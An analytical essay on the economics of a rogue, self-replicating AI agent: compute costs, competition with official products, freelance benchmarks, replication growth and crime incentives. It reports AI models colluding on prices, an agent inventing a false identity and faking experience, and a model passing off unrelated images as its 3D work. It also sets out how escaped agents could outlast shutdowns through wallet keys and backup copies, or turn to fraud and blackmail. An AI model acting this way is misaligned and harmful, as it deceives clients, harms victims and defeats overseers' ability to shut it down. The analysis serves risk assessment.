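### The lag of open-weight models

The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to an Epoch AI estimate from May. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a three-month estimate from October 2025 and more recent estimates of six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for working out furniture assembly from photos. Those two skills may have larger gaps than average, so the newer estimates don't show that the overall lag has grown.

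The lag reduces a seller's price less on jobs where the buyer can test the work before paying. Suppose a working program is worth $40 to the shop owner, and a closed model gets it right 90 percent of the time and an open-weight model 80 percent. If she has to pay whether or not the program works, she should want about $4 off for the weaker model. If she can test the program in a minute and pay only if it works, the discount can be much smaller because she loses little by trying the weaker model.

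For many jobs, an open-weight model may do as well as a closed one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. But if an open-weight model can do the job, the client can also pay a host to run it. If the shop owner knows that a host would charge her 40 cents instead of $3, the most she will pay the agent falls from $8 to $5.40. If only the newest closed models can write her program, an agent with an open-weight model can't sell it to her at any price.

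### What a token costs to produce

The cost of running a model is the hourly rent of the hardware divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. Per million tokens, that is

$$C = \frac{10^6 \times H}{3600 \times T \times U}$$

Here $H$ is the rent in dollars per hour and $T$ is the maximum number of tokens the hardware can produce per second. $U$ is utilization, the share of that maximum it actually produces.

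Openzeka (2026), a distributor of Nvidia hardware, ran Kimi K3 on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and got 1,759 tokens a second when it sent 64 requests at once. Take that as the peak. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a median advertised price of $9.32 an hour for a B300 in early November, so eight of them cost about $75 an hour. At 80 percent utilization, a million tokens would cost $14.70. At 10 percent, they would cost $118. (Rents move quickly. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 in late November, which would make both figures 16 percent higher.)

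Utilization can be low even when the chips never stop working. For each token, the chips have to fetch parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A server with many requests can fetch the parameters once for several of them, which is called batching. Openzeka's results show how much difference batching makes.

| Requests at once | Tokens a second per request | Tokens a second in total | Rent per million tokens |
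|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 | $205 |
| 4 | 73 | 293 | $71 |
| 16 | 44 | 703 | $29 |
| 64 | 27 | 1,759 | $12 |

Each request gets slower when 64 run at once, but the total speed rises about 17 times. If the shop owner's program takes 100,000 tokens, the agent would spend $20.50 on rent if it ran that job alone and about $1.20 if it ran it alongside 63 others. Openzeka also tried speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. This raised the speed of a single request to 188 tokens a second, which would cut the rent for the program to $11, still more than the $8 the shop owner would pay.

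Patil found a similar pattern on an older chip, the H100. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, cost $7.60 per million output tokens at one request a second, 79 cents at ten requests a second and 32 cents at fifty. Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model run on two chips, cost $15.25 at one request a second, slightly more than the $15 Anthropic charged for output from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far stronger model.

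Patil treats one request a second, or 86,400 a day, as nearly idle. An agent that did 100 jobs a day, with 20 requests each, would send 2,000 a day, or one every 43 seconds. If it rented eight B300s around the clock for this work, it would pay about $1,790 a day, or about $18 a job.

The agent would do much better to collect a day's orders and work on them together. At 100,000 tokens a job, two hours of rent would be enough, or about $1.50 a job. Clients who are used to human freelancers probably won't mind waiting until the evening. A company that serves chatbot users can't make them wait, so it has to leave some capacity unused. In Patil's tests, a server that had to begin nearly every answer within 0.3 seconds, and then keep up a steady pace, cost 13 to 91 percent more per token than one with no such limits. Being able to wait is therefore an advantage for the agent, though developers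 already pass on some of the same saving to customers through the discount for work that can wait.

All these figures depend on the kind of work. Openzeka's prompts were only about 128 tokens long, and agents read far more. When Lambda ran Kimi K3 on 16 B200 chips, with 8,192 tokens in and 2,048 out, it got 298 output tokens a second from 32 simultaneous requests. At that speed, and at Sarı's median price of $7.99 an hour per B200, the shop owner's program would cost about $12. But Lambda used random text, so the server couldn't reuse earlier computation the way it can when an agent keeps resending the same growing record.

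*Running Kimi K3 on B300*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that each chip handled 6,083 tokens a second for coding agents, counting both the tokens the model read and those it wrote. At $9.32 an hour, that is 43 cents per million tokens, so a program that involved two million tokens in total would cost about 85 cents. Part of the gap between $12 and 85 cents comes from how well engineers set up the server. A capable agent may be good at that, since most of the software is free to download, but it can't get the same results without a steady supply of work.

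### What the agent doesn't have to pay for

An escaped model doesn't have to recover the cost of training. This is the saving people mention most often, but it matters less than it seems to, because training is a sunk cost, which the developer has already paid and can't get back.

Suppose a developer spent $1 billion training a model and charges the shop owner $3 for the tokens her program uses, which cost 44 cents to serve. An agent with a copy of the model offers to do the same work for $2. If the developer cuts its price to $1.50, it makes $1.06 more than it would by losing her business, and that amount would be the same if training had cost nothing. In the short run, the developer can gain from her business at any price above 44 cents, so the agent can win a price war only if its own serving costs are lower.

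Developers may have reasons not to match a rogue agent's price. If a developer's chips are all in use, selling to the shop owner for $1.50 means turning away somebody who would pay $3, so its lowest sensible price is closer to $3. It would also struggle to cut the price for her alone. A developer that sold a million such jobs a day would lose $1.5 million a day by cutting its price from $3 to $1.50 for everyone, far more than a few rogue agents could take from it.

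An agent with a copied model has no training costs to recover, so it could undercut the developer, at least until developers started a price war with each other. This gives it no advantage over hosts of open-weight models, which have no training costs to recover either.

The agent also has no staff. That would save a small business a lot of money, but big hosts spread their salaries over many tokens. If a host employed 20 people at $300,000 each and ran Kimi K3 on 1,000 B300s at 80 percent of Openzeka's peak, salaries would add about $1.10 per million tokens, or 11 cents to the shop owner's program. Lawyers, safety tests and other compliance work also cost less per job as a company grows.

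How much a rogue agent gains by not paying tax depends on the kind of tax. A tax on profits takes little from a competitor whose margins are already thin. A sales tax matters more. Britain's 20 percent VAT, for example, would add 60 cents to a $3 fee. But many business clients can claim it back, so an agent that doesn't charge it gains an advantage mainly with private individuals.

### What it pays extra for

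Apart from idle hardware, the agent's biggest cost disadvantage is probably its rental terms. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) estimates that a company pays about $23 an hour to own a machine with eight B300s for five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. Renting the same chips costs about $40 an hour at Sarı's median price for reserved capacity, and $75 on demand. The table applies these prices to Openzeka's peak for Kimi K3.

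| Utilization | Owns the chips | Reserves them | Rents on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $4.50 per million tokens | $7.90 | $14.70 |
| 10% | $36 | $63 | $118 |

An agent that rents chips on demand and keeps them 10 percent utilized would pay 26 times as much per token as an owner who keeps them 80 percent utilized. Even at equal utilization, it would pay about three times as much. The extra $10.20 per million tokens is far more than the $1.10 it saves on salaries.

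Reserving chips requires money in advance. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a typical prepayment of 25 percent on longer contracts. For eight B300s over a year, that would be about $88,000, more than the $61,000 a year that the agent in the earlier example made from 100 jobs a day. The agent would also lose the prepayment if it had to leave.

On-demand chips aren't always available. SemiAnalysis recorded on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and Sarı could confirm that only 10 percent of B300 listings were available in early November. The rent of a B200 rose 120 percent between January and October, according to Andreessen Horowitz figures reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Smaller buyers may also have less bargaining power than large technology companies, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU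 price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*.

Advertised prices may be higher than what most customers pay. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price at $3.53, compared with $2.74 for actual transactions. Some of the difference probably comes from negotiation, which is harder for a buyer that can't give its name. But the agent can shop around, and Sarı found H200 chips at prices from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour.

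The agent can also rent spare capacity that providers sell at a discount because they can take it back at short notice. Sarı puts this discount at about 46 percent for the newest chips. A B300 would then cost about $5.06 an hour, close to the reserved price but without a long commitment. If interruptions wasted a quarter of the agent's work, the price per useful hour would rise to $6.75, still well below the undiscounted $9.32. This suits jobs that the agent can stop and resume, but lawful companies use the same discount.

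Large hosts can also use hardware that a small seller wouldn't have enough customers to keep busy. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares ordinary B200 servers with a rack that links 72 newer chips. When each user gets 72 tokens a second, a million tokens cost 6 cents on the B200s and 1 cent on the rack. At 109 tokens a second, they cost 8 cents on the B200s and 10 cents on the rack. So the rack saves money only for a company with many customers who accept the slower speed.

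Hiding adds costs that lawful sellers don't have. If the agent keeps a second copy running elsewhere so that one shutdown doesn't stop its work, its rent doubles. Keeping only the files in storage would be much cheaper, but a shutdown would then interrupt every job in progress, and clients might not pay for those jobs. Frequent moves would also make it harder to collect a day's orders and process them together, because each move risks losing the whole batch.

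An agent that wants to use an open-weight model is therefore usually better off buying tokens from a host. In the shop owner's case, it would pay a host 40 cents, bringing its total expenses to 90 cents. Running its own copy would cost about $1.70, assuming it had 63 other jobs to do at the same time. It would have reason to run its own copy if hosts closed its accounts or refused the work, or if it had a proprietary model that no host sells.

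Small models are an exception, because one cheap chip can run them. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) estimates that, for typical API work, running a model on one's own gaming graphics card takes 0.1 to 0.5 cents of electricity per million tokens. The hardware, spread over two years, adds 1 to 5 cents. An agent would probably have to rent the card. At Sarı's median price of 72 cents an hour for an RTX 5090, an agent running 30 million tokens a day would pay about 58 cents per million.

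At that price, the rent is a minor expense on most jobs. However, Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for such cards lagged the best models by up to a year. A client could also run the same model on her own graphics card, or pay a host very little to use it, so the agent would have little to charge for, even with its low costs.

An agent that didn't pay for its computing would avoid most of its operating cost, but it might not use that computing for low-paid work. Eight B300s currently rent for about $75 an hour, and the agent might prefer to use them to run more copies of itself or work on improving its model rather than to make posters for $5.

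## Which work is left, and what agents have earned so far

Cheap computing doesn't help an agent that can't do the work its clients want. A rogue agent running the same model as an official product will usually fail at the same jobs as the product, and one running a weaker model will fail at more. Most of the jobs that clients still can't do with an official product are therefore jobs the agent can't do either, and clients can use the product for the many jobs the agent can do.

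A rogue agent running on an unreleased model might have abilities that clients couldn't buy anywhere else, at least until the release. Otherwise, the agent can look for work that official products could do but refuse, clients who don't know that a product could do the job, or jobs where it can add something to what the model does. How much it could earn from these depends partly on how much paid work AI models can do at all.

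### How much freelance work the products can do

The best evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects for testing whether AI agents can finish freelance work by themselves. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 experienced Upwork freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They found a few dozen other projects elsewhere. Each project includes a brief, any files needed for the job and the finished work. The people who did the work reported how long it took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60.

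In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent gets the same brief and files as the person who did the original project, and three people compare the two results. The agent's work passes if they think a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The RLI reports 94.4 percent agreement among the evaluators.

When the index came out in October 2025, the highest automation rate was 2.5 percent, from the agent Manus. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives much higher rates for newer models: 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. The leaderboard has no score for more recent models such as Claude Opus 5, so today's best products can probably do more.

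These models ran inside Claude Code and Codex CLI, which are official products, with only small changes. A rogue agent with a copy of Fable 5 could expect to finish about 16 percent of projects, roughly the same share as a client using Claude Code. One with a copy of Opus 4.8 could expect to finish about half as many. The client would need a setup similar to the one the Center for AI Safety gave each model, which included a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. Most people who want a job done, such as redesigning an engagement ring, would not arrange all of that.

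Suppose an agent did equally well on cheap and expensive projects, and clients paid the average price of $632.60 for acceptable work and nothing for the rest. The table compares the agent's expected payment per attempt with the most the testers let each model spend.

| Model | Automation rate | Expected payment per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $40 | $50 |
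| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

The testers set the limits high enough that most attempts wouldn't reach them, so actual costs were lower. It isn't clear which models, if any, would have lost money.

But $632.60 is a price for human work. If Fable 5 can do a project, the client can get it from Claude Code for at most $150 in tokens and some of her own time, and a rival seller can do the same. Prices should fall first on the projects that the agent can do. Mazeika and colleagues define "dollars earned" as the total human price of all the projects an AI completes. This is a reasonable measure of how much human work the AI could replace, but an agent would probably earn much less. They also calculate how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if clients use AI wherever it succeeds at a lower cost. That calculation leaves out failed attempts,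 which would account for most of an agent's spending if it failed 84 percent of the time.

An agent could improve its odds of success by choosing which projects to take. Agents' early successes were mostly in sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and data retrieval. But a client can already get a passable logo or report by typing a few sentences into a chatbot.

Real clients may also be harder to satisfy than the evaluators. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a freelancer's whole job. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and an agent selling its labor would have to talk to clients about nearly everything.

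### Work that official products refuse

Official products refuse some requests because the work is illegal or dangerous, and others because the developer doesn't want to be associated with it. Erotic fiction, for example, is legal in many countries, but some products won't write it. A client refused by one product can try another developer's, so a rogue agent avoids competing with official products only on work that all of them refuse. Even then, a developer can start competing for that work by relaxing its rules.

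An agent that buys tokens from a developer will get the same refusals its clients would get. To sell work that the developer's model refuses, the agent needs another model that will do it. People can modify open-weight models to refuse less, but clients can use those models too.

Suppose a client would pay up to $200 for something that every official product refuses to do. A modified open-weight model could do it for 40 cents and an hour of her time, which she values at $40. Managing the agent would take $10 worth of her time, so she would pay it at most $30.40, even if she trusted it completely. The modified model sets the price ceiling here, as the official product did before.

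If the work is too hard for the modified model, the agent may still have to compete with human criminals, who already have customers and can use AI themselves. Its one real advantage over them is that it can't go to prison, so it doesn't need the extra pay they want for taking that risk. It could charge less and still make a good profit, until other rogue agents started undercutting it.

The agent's anonymity also matters less in refused work. On ordinary jobs it loses business to freelancers with verified names, but people who sell unlawful services mostly hide their names too. Clients may want a large discount from every seller, since they can hardly sue one who cheats them. A rogue agent would probably be at the smallest disadvantage in refused work, but it's hard to say how much money is in it because neither buyers nor sellers publish accounts.

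### Clients who don't know what the products can do

Many firms have been slow to adopt AI, so an agent could find clients who don't realise that an official product would do the job. But people who already use AI seem to be learning what else it can do. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users. Of the messages about tasks specific to an occupation, 43.5 percent concerned an occupation other than the user's own. A marketer, for instance, might ask for help with a broken website instead of waiting for a developer. The study doesn't cover people who have never used ChatGPT, who are the clients the agent would most like to find.

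Freelancers and agencies want these clients too, and have little reason to mention how easy the work has become. If the agent admits to being an AI, it reminds the client that AI can do the job. If it pretends to be human, it has to keep up the pretence through calls and identity checks while bidding against people who don't have to pretend.

### What a seller can add

One way an agent might get better results than others using the same model is to keep trying. Suppose an official product has a 16 percent chance of getting a project right, and the client gives up after one failure. If attempts succeeded or failed independently, an agent that made five would have a 58 percent chance of at least one success. In practice, the gain would be smaller because a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason, and the client could also tell the official product to try again.

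The agent also has to recognise which attempt is good enough. The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to inspect finished projects and judge whether a client would accept them. This judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed only 6.25 percent. The evaluators therefore rejected at least 65 percent of the projects the judge approved, so an agent that relied on it would disappoint most of its clients.

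One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why checking is difficult. The client wanted a bathroom redesigned, with a 3D model and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 made a crude, malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture that wasn't made from it. To notice this, the judge would have had to open the 3D file and look at the shapes, and current AI models still struggle to use that kind of software.

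Checking can still add value. When the testers had a second agent criticise each piece of work while the first revised it, the results improved. In Scale Labs' analysis of early agents' failures, about 36 percent had missing or unfinished parts, and about 18 percent had file problems, such as corrupt or empty files. A careful seller could catch many of these. But about 46 percent were poor-quality work, which checking alone would not fix.

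An agent could also sell the service of combining several AI tools in one project. According to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, clients increasingly want new combinations of skills in AI-related projects. For a product video, an agent could write the script, generate the pictures, add a voice and edit the result, so the client wouldn't have to learn four tools. But freelancers can do this with the same tools, and developers keep adding more of these tools to their own products.

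An agent could hire a person for a step that the model can't do. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) summarises an Upwork report in which agents working alone completed only a limited share of even simple tasks, but did much better with human help, particularly when people stepped in several times. Upwork makes money from human help, so it has an interest in this result, but the result is plausible. Current models can't reliably transcribe music, for example. An agent could produce a rough transcription, pay a musician $15 to correct it and sell it for $30. But the musician could use the same AI, deal with the client directly and keep the agent's share.

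### Agents that run shops

The best-known tests that count both an agent's income and its costs involve vending machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes one by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In a simulation, an agent runs a vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt if it misses ten payments, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

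The agent's instructions set the cost of its output at $100 per million tokens. A run takes 60 to 100 million tokens, so the business has to cover $6,000 to $10,000 before it makes a profit. If the agent could run Kimi K3 for $14.70 per million, as in the earlier estimate for well-used rented chips, the bill would be about $900 to $1,500. The same vending machine could easily be profitable at the lower price but have no chance of a profit at the higher one.

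In a later version, several agents run competing vending machines and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices once they learned they would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Fable 5 had formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs, according to Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news.

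So agents might sometimes avoid the undercutting that Bertrand described. But if a group of rogue agents agreed to charge the shop owner $30 for her program, she could still use the official product instead. To keep the price up, they would need the developers and lawful freelancers to join the agreement.

Agents have also run real shops, with mixed results. In Project Vend, a collaboration between Anthropic and Andon Labs, an agent looked for suppliers, answered customers and set prices. The first phase lost money because the agent made mistakes and gave discounts that customers could exploit (IntuitionLabs, *Andon Labs' Project Vend*, 2026). The shop did better in the second phase, but the experimenters had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles all at once, so we can't tell which change helped. Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, took in 44,000 Swedish kronor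 in sales. It lost money on at least one event, and we can't tell whether it made a profit overall without knowing its costs.

Running a shop tests some of the skills an agent would need to sell its labor, such as budgeting, bargaining and not falling for tricks. But customers buy from a vending machine because it is nearby and has cold drinks, which a chatbot can't supply. Competition from AI developers therefore barely affects the shop's retail margin. A shop also needs people to handle the goods. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the company's staff might help an agent with ordering and restocking for a fee. An agent that fixes code doesn't need people to handle goods, but its clients can buy the same service elsewhere.

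### A simulated search for work

In 2026, Paras Chopra put two agents in a position closer to a rogue agent's, in an experiment he describes in Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive*. He told each agent to make money "by any means necessary" and warned that it would die if it ran out of tokens. Every $100 it deposited in a Bitcoin wallet would buy it another million tokens. Letting the agents onto the real internet would have been irresponsible, so he had another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, make up the search results, web pages and emails they received.

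Two agents, one with 10,000 tokens and the other with a million, looked for freelance jobs, surveys, sign-up bonuses and rewards for finding software bugs. The agent with 10,000 tokens repeatedly expressed worry about its budget and ruled out most options because they would use too many tokens. It also refused to cheat, and finally said it would "rather die honest at 418 tokens".

The agent with a million tokens was less scrupulous. It opened an account on a site that offered small payments and submitted text from five images for a possible $10 tip. When another site asked for its real name, it invented one, along with a date of birth, an address and a phone number. It also applied for a $120 spreadsheet job, claiming experience it couldn't back up. It was still waiting for replies when it reached Chopra's limit of 50 turns, and neither agent earned anything.

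Two runs can't establish much, and Chopra calls them exploratory. Ten thousand tokens is also very little, since the 20-step job in the earlier example would use ten times as many. Both agents suspected they were in a simulation, which may have changed how they behaved. When Chopra tried adding a line saying the world was real, the agent only thought more about whether it was in a simulation.

The bigger problem is that GPT-5.6 Terra decided whether anyone got paid. It didn't need a spreadsheet fixed, had no $120 to lose, and didn't have to choose between the agent and a cheaper product. The second agent could have earned a lot with a simulator that approved payments more readily, so the lack of earnings is almost no evidence of what real clients would pay.

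### What real customers have paid

A few agents seem to have made money from real customers. The best-documented case is Pip, an agent on iLands, a platform that appeared in July 2026. Its users create AI characters with memories, internet access and a limited supply of tokens. A character that runs out of tokens stops until somebody adds more money. newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία* reports about 80,000 active agents on the platform.

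On 9 September, Pip emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge and Google DeepMind, asking for small paid jobs such as portraits or web research. Shevlin posted the email online and it went viral. According to iLands figures reported in A1.ro's *Un agent AI de doar 12 zile și-a căutat singur de muncă*, Pip made $70 within 48 hours and was due another $56. One client paid $20 for a web page, and another paid $50 for a description of Pip's experience as an AI agent.

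These are mostly the platform's own claims, and iLands benefits from the publicity. SMARTmania's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat* identifies Shevlin as the client who paid the $50. If that's right, a named person could confirm the payment, but newmoney attributes it to a different user. Pip also wasn't rogue, since a company hosted it and could have switched it off.

An official product couldn't quite have replaced Pip in the $50 job. Any chatbot can write two pages about being an AI, but the client wanted them from Pip, which had just been in the news, so the seller's identity, unusually, raised the price. This probably wouldn't work for many agents. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, says he received 40 such emails in a single week, and with that many, any one is unlikely to go viral.

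Other reported earnings are weaker evidence. Qu and colleagues cite a report by Benavides of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The money, about 10 cents a post before costs, came from a publishing platform's payment scheme, so it doesn't count as labor earnings. In the Remote Labor Index, agents redid old freelance projects as a test and no client paid for the results, though Qu and colleagues describe it as showing agents completing freelance projects on Upwork.

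A podcast claimed that an agent built with OpenClaw was making $8,000 a month. According to ClawBeat's *An OpenClaw Agent ‘Made $8K/mo.’ A Human Closed All 17 Clients* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Medium article, the agent spent about $20 on tokens and $400 on postage to send 350 postcards. A human salesperson then signed up all 17 clients, and a marketing agency did the work. The agent's contribution may have been valuable, but the clients were paying for the agency's service.

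Some agents have earned nothing. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of an AI agent with a $100 budget and 60 days to make $10,000. The agent sells a $39 guide to running a similar agent. At the end of the second day, it had 24 visitors and no sales. Two days is too short to judge a business, but according to the log, another AI-run business selling much the same thing still reported no revenue on its website after about 200 days. Both sell a product that their customers could probably get an AI to write.

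None of this shows what an agent could charge for ordinary work when competing with official products. To find out, someone would have to let a supervised agent bid for jobs for several months against freelancers who use the same models, with clients who know what those models can do. They would then have to publish every payment and cost. Upwork could probably do this most easily because it already handles the bids and payments.

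## What thin margins would mean for a rogue agent

A rogue agent that only breaks even can keep running but can't grow. With a small profit, it could grow slowly, at a rate that depends heavily on its markup.

### How fast a markup compounds

Take an agent that puts all its money into computing for paid jobs, then spends everything it earns on more of them. With a markup of $m$, each dollar it spends comes back as $1 + m$ dollars. This takes $T$ days, because the agent pays for its tokens or chips first and the client pays later. An agent that starts with $F_0$ dollars will have, after $t$ days,

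$$F(t) = F_0\,(1+m)^{t/T}$$

Its money has doubled when $(1+m)^{t/T} = 2$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the doubling time:

$$D = \frac{T \ln 2}{\ln(1+m)}$$

| Markup | Doubling time if payment takes 14 days | Doubling time if payment takes 1 day | What $1,000 becomes in a year, with 14-day payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 490 days | 35 days | $1,680 |
| 20% | 53 days | 4 days | $116,000 |
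| 100% | 14 days | 1 day | $70 billion |

The $70 billion figure is absurd, because it is more than four times Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. It comes from assuming that the agent can always find more clients at the same price. The formula also assumes that nobody bans the agent and that it never loses money.

Prompt payment can matter more than a good price. An agent that earns a 2 percent markup and is paid the next day grows faster than one that earns 20 percent and waits two weeks. This gives an agent a reason to prefer small jobs that clients can check quickly, although those are the jobs official products do best.

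At a 2 percent markup, a few clients who don't pay are enough to stop the agent's funds from growing. Suppose the agent spends $1 on each of 20 jobs and one client doesn't pay. It collects $1.02 from each of the other 19, or $19.38, and loses 62 cents. If that kept happening, its funds would halve in about 308 days. At a markup of $m$, an agent breaks even when a share $m/(1+m)$ of its jobs go unpaid, which is one in 51 at a 2 percent markup, one in six at 20 percent and half at 100 percent.

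Bans would also set an agent back longer if its margins were thin. If a marketplace closed the agent's account and kept 40 percent of the agent's money, the agent would take about a year to recover with a 2 percent markup, compared with 39 days with a 20 percent markup.

### Shutdowns and copies

Qu and colleagues expect a self-sovereign agent and its copies to survive as a lineage once new copies start faster than people shut old ones down. Each new copy needs money for computing, so the markup limits how fast copies can start. If a shutdown also destroys a copy's working funds, the lineage can grow only if the average copy lasts longer than $T/\ln(1+m)$ days, where $T$ is the number of days until payment and $m$ is the markup. With 14-day payment, that is 707 days at a 2 percent markup, 77 days at 20 percent and 20 days at 100 percent. At a 2 percent markup, hosts and police could therefore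 shrink the population even if copies lasted nearly two years on average.

A shutdown may not destroy the money, though. An agent that keeps its funds in a cryptocurrency wallet can spend them from any computer that has the key. If a host closed the agent's server, the agent might lose only the jobs in progress and start again elsewhere. A lineage with thin margins could then survive many more shutdowns than these figures suggest, provided its backup copies had the key.

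Some agents can also copy themselves for almost nothing. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents built on OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and use a model that runs elsewhere. An agent like this could make a thousand copies of its files in minutes. But the copies would still have to buy tokens, so a thousand of them sharing one agent's income could together do only about as much work as one agent.

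A growing population also lowers the price of what it sells. In the earlier example of two competing hosts, clients would order 100 jobs a day at a price of zero, and 10 fewer for each dollar added to the price. Suppose copies of one rogue agent are the only sellers in such a market, and each job costs them $3.50.

| Jobs a day | Price | Markup | Total profit a day | Doubling time with 14-day payment |
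|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $8.00 | 129% | $90 | 12 days |
| 40 | $6.00 | 71% | $100 | 18 days |
| 60 | $4.00 | 14% | $30 | 73 days |
| 65 | $3.50 | 0% | $0 | never |

Together, the copies make less profit from 60 jobs a day than from 20. If they shared their profits, they would do best to stop at 32 or 33 jobs a day and look for another market. If each copy kept its own earnings, they would undercut each other until they only broke even, even without competition from AI developers.

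Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. Copies might have independent wallets, share one with the developer who released them, or each keep a private wallet and pay the developer part of their surplus as a kind of tax. They think the two arrangements that give the developer money are more likely to appear early. The tax would slow growth. If the developer took half the profit from a 20 percent markup, the doubling time would rise from 53 days to 102.

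### What the replication scenarios assume

In Alvin Ånestrand's scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), AI agents begin to spread across the cloud in mid-2026. They number about 100,000 by November and about a million in early 2027. Seventy percent of the November population focuses on making money, legally and illegally. An unknown person or AI sets up a freelance marketplace for rogue AIs on the dark web.

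If this tenfold growth took five months and came entirely from reinvested earnings, agents paid after 14 days would need a markup of about 24 percent after losses from unpaid jobs, bans and shutdowns. In the scenario, most of the money-making agents also send some of their income to the people who released them. Sending half of their profit would raise the required markup to about 48 percent.

However, earnings don't have to pay for all the growth. In Ånestrand's scenario, agents often start with cryptocurrency from their creators, and governments fund another fifth of them for cyberwarfare. New agents also keep joining the population. The scenario could therefore happen with low wages if sponsors or crime supplied enough of the money. It is still far from what has happened so far, since not even one rogue agent is known to have supported itself through paid work.

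The parable of the coding agent with $50, also in *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, starts with wider margins. The agent marks up its first job by a third. For one agent to become about a thousand in six months, the population would have to double every 18 days, which it could do at that markup if clients paid within about a week. After competition narrows the margins, one survivor stops working for clients and builds its own software business, while another starts taking deposits and disappearing.

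In a scenario by Steven McCulloch, crime comes earlier. Somebody gives a jailbroken agent (one whose safety training no longer restrains it) a token budget and tells it to make money by any means or die. The agent does whatever it takes, and profitable agents multiply. Competition from official products would do little to prevent this, because the agent doesn't need clients to prefer its work.

### Money from crime

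Thin margins limit what a rogue agent can earn by working, but not what it can steal. An agent that started with $1,000 and reinvested everything at a 2 percent markup each fortnight would need about four and a half years to reach $10,000, while one successful $9,000 fraud would get it there immediately.

In Hyperdimensional, Ball guesses that many self-sovereign agents will turn to crime because it sometimes pays better than gig work. He expects agents to be good at hacking companies for private data. They could also search enormous public datasets for evidence of affairs and other secrets, then use it for blackmail. A human criminal would take far too long to do this to millions of people.

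An agent might start breaking the law without anyone telling it to. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that starts with a harmless purpose and keeps adjusting its methods to raise revenue. If spam or phishing earns more than honest work, the agent may gradually shift to it and get better at it with practice.

Low wages could encourage crime both by making work less profitable and by leaving an agent with less to lose. Suppose, for illustration, that each fortnight an agent can either put all its savings into work sold at a 2 percent markup or attempt a fraud. The fraud costs $100 in tokens and has a 30 percent chance of bringing in $500, so it makes $50 on average. It also carries a 10 percent chance that the agent loses its savings. If the agent has $1,000, that risk costs it $100 on average, so fraud loses $50 while work makes $20. If it has $200, the risk costs only $20, so fraud makes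 $30 and work makes $4.

In this example, fraud pays better than work for any agent with savings below about $417. If work paid a 20 percent markup, that threshold would fall to about $167. So low wages make work less attractive and leave the agent with less to lose.

The argument that poverty would push an agent toward crime assumes that the agent cares only about money. Qu and colleagues think that good alignment could make an agent refuse crime even when it pays, though they don't expect this to work every time. In Paras Chopra's simulation, the better-funded agent was the one that cheated, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. This was only one pair of runs, but it suggests that an agent's training may matter more than how much money it has.

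Criminals face competition too, because a fraud that is easy for one agent is also easy for its copies and for human criminals. Victims also learn to protect themselves. In the parable, the agents that take deposits go on to post fake jobs and collect other agents' work without paying. The cheated agents start building a platform with escrow, where a third party holds the payment until the work is done. Escrow would also protect human clients from sellers who take a deposit and disappear.

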